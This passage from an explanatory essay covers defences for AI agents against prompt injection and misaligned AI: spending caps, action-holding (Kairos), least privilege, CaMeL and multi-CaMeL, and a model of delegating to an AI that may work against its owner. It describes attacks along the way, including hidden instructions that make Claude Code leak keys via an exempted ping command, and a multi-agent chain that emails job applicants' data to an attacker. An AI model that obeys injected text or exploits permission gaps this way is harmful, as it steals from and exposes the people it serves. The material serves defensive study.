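The manufacturer can instead make a false acceptance less costly. Suppose it pays no more than $5,000 to a changed account until the supplier confirms, through the contact details already on file, that the money has arrived. It also waits 24 hours before any change takes effect and automatically notifies the supplier at the old address. Assume half of the frauds are discovered during that day.

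These limits also inconvenience honest suppliers. Say the cap costs each accepted supplier $20 in extra handling and the delay costs another $20. Refusing an honest request still costs $400, but accepting it now costs $40, so the difference between the two falls to $360. The threshold formula, 1 / (1 + cost ratio), then gives:

| Limits | Cost of a false acceptance | Cost of a false rejection | Cost ratio | Threshold |
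|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $40,000 | $400 | 100 | 1% |
| $5,000 cap | $5,000 | $380 | 13 | 7% |
| $5,000 cap and 24-hour delay | $2,500 | $360 | 7 | 13% |

With limits, 10% is the best of the three settings in the earlier example. It costs about $592,000 over 10,000 requests, including the $40 for every honest supplier the agent accepts. The best setting without limits cost $1.20 million.

The limits help most if the classifier fails. If thieves find a wording that always fools it, the total rises to about $717,000 with the limits and a 10% threshold, compared with $4.4 million without the limits and with a 2% threshold. The limits also discourage attacks. At the 10% threshold, half of the hostile requests get through and each of those brings in $2,500 on average, so a thief who spends $2,000 on an attack can expect to earn back only $1,250.

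The cap has to cover the total that all the manufacturer's agents pay to a supplier's new account. Otherwise, a thief can collect the $40,000 in eight payments of $5,000, or get a second agent to pay as well. The delay works only if somebody reads the notice. If the thief controls the inbox at the supplier's old address, the manufacturer will still pay the thief, a day later.

### Holding an action until it becomes permanent

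Agents can also do damage that a spending cap does not prevent, such as deleting files or leaking data. *Kairos* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that postpones the decision on a doubtful action until just before its effects become irreversible. The agent runs inside a virtual machine, an isolated computer simulated in software. Changes to files go into a temporary copy. If a doubtful request would change something outside the virtual machine, the system holds it and gives the agent a stand-in reply so it can keep working. Fixed rules decide the clear cases, and another model or a person decides the rest after seeing what the agent did next.

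The extra time can reveal an attack. In one example, an online guide tells a coding agent to install a script that runs whenever the agent saves a version of the project. Many legitimate guides do the same, so the attack becomes visible only when the script runs and tries to send out a private key. At that point the script still exists only in the temporary copy, so the system can discard it.

On the AgentDojo benchmark with GPT-4.1, Kairos cut successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%. The agent completed 85.1% of honest tasks, about as many as with no defence. When Hempel and colleagues made the system refuse every doubtful action immediately, it completed only 42.7% of honest tasks and was no safer. In a separate test with a weaker model, where the attacker kept rewriting the attacks, 8.8% succeeded, compared with 52.4% without a defence.

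Holding an action works badly when the next step needs the actual result of the held action. On a benchmark of open-ended tasks that contained attacks, the agent completed 37.1% of tasks with Kairos and 55.5% without it, mainly because later steps depended on actions still on hold. The purchasing agent's work is better suited to holding because the agent can enter a new account in a draft register and prepare the payment, and neither has to become final until Friday.

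### Narrow permissions

Security engineers follow a principle called least privilege, which gives each part of a system only the permissions its job requires. An attacker cannot misuse a tool that the agent doesn't have. The manufacturer's inventory agent needs to read suppliers' emails but not to edit bank details. The purchasing agent could be allowed to pay any account in the register, with only accounts staff able to add new ones.

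*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes an attack that got past Claude Code's approval rules because one permission was too broad. Instructions hidden in a code file told the agent to read secret keys and send them out using ping, a command that tests network connections. Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to strangers, but its developers had mistakenly exempted ping. The rules worked as written, but fixed rules only protect against the dangers their authors identify.

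Permissions are also hard to set in advance because an agent's tasks change. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent asked to comment on one issue in a software project, which only needs permission to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions, and the system has to infer them from an ordinary sentence. *Bounded Agents* (2026) reports that limiting what agents can delegate to each other reduced their usefulness by 8.6 percentage points in a test with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

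### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, goes further by preventing untrusted text from choosing the agent's actions. Suppose a clerk asks it to pay the steel supplier's March invoice:

1. A privileged model sees the clerk's request but not the invoice. It writes a short program to find the invoice, read the amount and pay it to the account on file.
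2. A quarantined model reads the invoice and returns the amount. It has no tools.
3. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks security rules before every action.

An instruction hidden in the invoice cannot add a step, because the model that wrote the program never received it. It can still corrupt a value, for example by inflating the amount. The security rules are meant to catch dangerous values, such as the altered recipient address described in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). The manufacturer could require every account number to come from its own register.

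*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* says CaMeL performs tasks about as well as an ordinary agent, but later tests found large losses. Hempel and colleagues found that, with GPT-4.1, CaMeL let through only 0.2% of attacks but completed 38.0% of honest tasks, compared with 82.7% without a defence. In *SecureClaw* (2026), it stopped all 629 attacks and completed 29 of 97 honest tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports an average loss of 21.6 percentage points across five models on a different benchmark. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the loss was 13.4 points.

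The security rules account for some of these differences. Hempel and colleagues switched them on, while Peters-Gill and colleagues tested the design without any. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports tests of both setups. CaMeL blocked every attack with the rules on, but it became much less useful. When the rules were off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against the model MiMo-v2.5.

Much of the remaining loss comes from planning before seeing any data. If the March invoice turns out to refer to a separate price list, an ordinary agent can find it, but CaMeL can do so only if its program already included that step. In *ATrust*, Zhang and Lu (2026) propose a looser approach that starts by trusting only the user's request and gradually admits outside information the task needs. They report that it had the best overall balance of security and usefulness among the defences they compared.

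CaMeL's protection can also fail when agents work together, even if each one uses it. Peters-Gill et al. showed this with three agents that had to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. One agent read a database containing a hidden instruction and returned the text as untrusted data. The coordinating agent put a summary of that text in its message to the third agent. The third agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so its privileged model read the hidden instruction and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

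The paper's solution, multi-CaMeL, gives each message two compartments, one for instructions and one for data. The interpreter blocks anything derived from a tool's output from entering the instruction compartment. In the paper's tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents and never with multi-CaMeL. The extra compartment lowered task success by 3.2 percentage points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

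Untrusted data can still determine which of the planned steps the agents take. The guarantee also applies only to agents arranged in a hierarchy, where each agent takes orders from one other agent. It does not cover a supplier's agent at another company.

### Delegating to an AI that may be misaligned

So far, the attacker has been outside the agent. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) ask how much freedom to give an AI that may itself be working against its owner. In their model, a designer must decide which patients get a risky treatment. Treating a patient is worth 1 if the patient benefits and −1 if not, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. The AI is either fully aligned with the designer or fully opposed, and the designer can't tell which.

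The designer can limit the AI in two ways. One is to fix the share of patients it treats but let it choose which ones. The other is to restrict how much its information can reveal about who will benefit.

Suppose an AI chooses which of 180 patients to treat, and 80 of them would benefit. It scores +1 for each treated patient who benefits and −1 for each who doesn't. If the AI can see everything and must treat 80 people, an aligned AI treats exactly those who benefit and scores +80, while a misaligned one treats 80 who don't and scores −80. If the AI must treat only 30 people, and its information can never single out a group in which fewer than a third would benefit, an aligned AI can still find 30 who benefit and score +30. A misaligned AI can score no lower than −10, by choosing 10 people who benefit and 20 who don't.

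| Limits on the AI | Best case | Worst case | Score with 5/8 of the weight on the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, nobody treated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Treats 80, sees everything | +80 | −80 | −20 |
| Treats 30, restricted information | +30 | −10 | **+5** |

A cautious designer should therefore reject the unrestricted AI but use the restricted one. Fudenberg and Liang define the risk-reward frontier as the set of available combinations in which the designer cannot improve either the best case or the worst case without worsening the other. If the AI has all the information, the frontier is a straight line on which each point gained in the best case means a point lost in the worst case. Treating fewer people moves the designer along this line without improving that ratio, but restricting the information does improve it. In the example, the designer gains 30 points in the best case and loses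 10 in the worst.

The best restriction lets the AI see conclusive evidence for departing from the designer's default, but not conclusive evidence for keeping to it. When most patients would not benefit from treatment, the default is to treat nobody, and an aligned AI is useful because it can find the exceptions. The designer should let the AI see conclusive signs that treatment will work, but hide conclusive signs that it will fail, which are more useful to a misaligned AI because it would pick those patients for treatment. When most patients would benefit, the default is to treat everyone, so the designer should let the AI see who would clearly be harmed and hide who would clearly benefit.

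The manufacturer could apply the same idea to its purchasing agent. If the agent refuses changes of bank account by default, it should see evidence that a change is genuine, such as a record of a confirming phone call. It doesn't need to know which suppliers rarely notice a missing payment, since that would mainly help an agent choose which supplier to steal from.

In the model, a designer first delegates decisions where the options are closest to equally good. Suppose treatment works for 44% of patients aged 18 to 39, 70% of those aged 40 to 75 and 10% of those over 75. A designer who cares almost only about the worst case delegates nothing. One who accepts a little more risk delegates decisions about the youngest group, because 44% is closest to the 50% at which treating and not treating are equally good. As the designer accepts more risk, the middle group follows, then the oldest. In close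 cases, the designer gives up little by departing from the default and can use input limits to rule out the worst mistakes.

When one mistake is worse than the other, the dividing line moves as it does in the threshold formula. For the purchasing agent, the line would be at 99% honest. The paper leaves out groups between 50% and such a high line, where most doubtful account changes would fall. It also assumes that the designer knows how revealing each piece of information could be, which is difficult to determine with real data. In a first version, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) used a simpler limit that works much like a spending cap. If only a quarter of patients need treatment and the AI sees only an attribute that separates 1% of them from the rest, it can cause at most 1% to be mistreated.

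### Are imperfect filters worth having?

Security researchers disagree about how much to rely on a filter that sometimes fails. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that if a monitor blocks forbidden access 99% of the time, attackers can exploit the other 1%. They compare the monitor to a memory protection in computer chips that stops data from running as a program, which would be of little use if it worked only most of the time. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on a model to separate instructions from data.

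This camp does not consider an agent safe just because it has passed many tests. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, discusses a system that withstood 6,000 attempts and accepts that training has made attacks much harder. Willison still advises against deploying an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

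Others point to improvements in the filters. Anthropic reports that new safeguards for its browser agent cut an adaptive attacker's success rate from 8.0% to 1.4% with Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on the newer model in 129 browser scenarios, though by the rule of thumb for small samples, the true rate could still be about 2%. Schneier considers prompt injection impossible to prevent in general but says developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

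The strongest argument for imperfect checks is that strict limits keep agents from finishing some honest tasks. Suppose one task in 100 contains an attack. By Hempel and colleagues' figures, choosing CaMeL over Kairos would prevent 2.5 more successful attacks in 10,000 tasks but leave about 4,700 more honest tasks unfinished. Choosing CaMeL therefore makes sense only if a successful attack is at least about 1,900 times as bad as an unfinished task. That ratio would fall if attackers adapted to Kairos or if stronger models lost less work under CaMeL.

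The disagreement is partly about what a filter is for. Even *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* supports continuing to make models more robust, as long as security doesn't depend on that alone. A filter that misses 1% of attacks is worth having if it guards $50 orders of drill bits, because the manufacturer can afford the misses. But a single fraudulent change of bank account can cost $40,000, so the manufacturer should keep the cap and the delay there even if the filter does well in tests.
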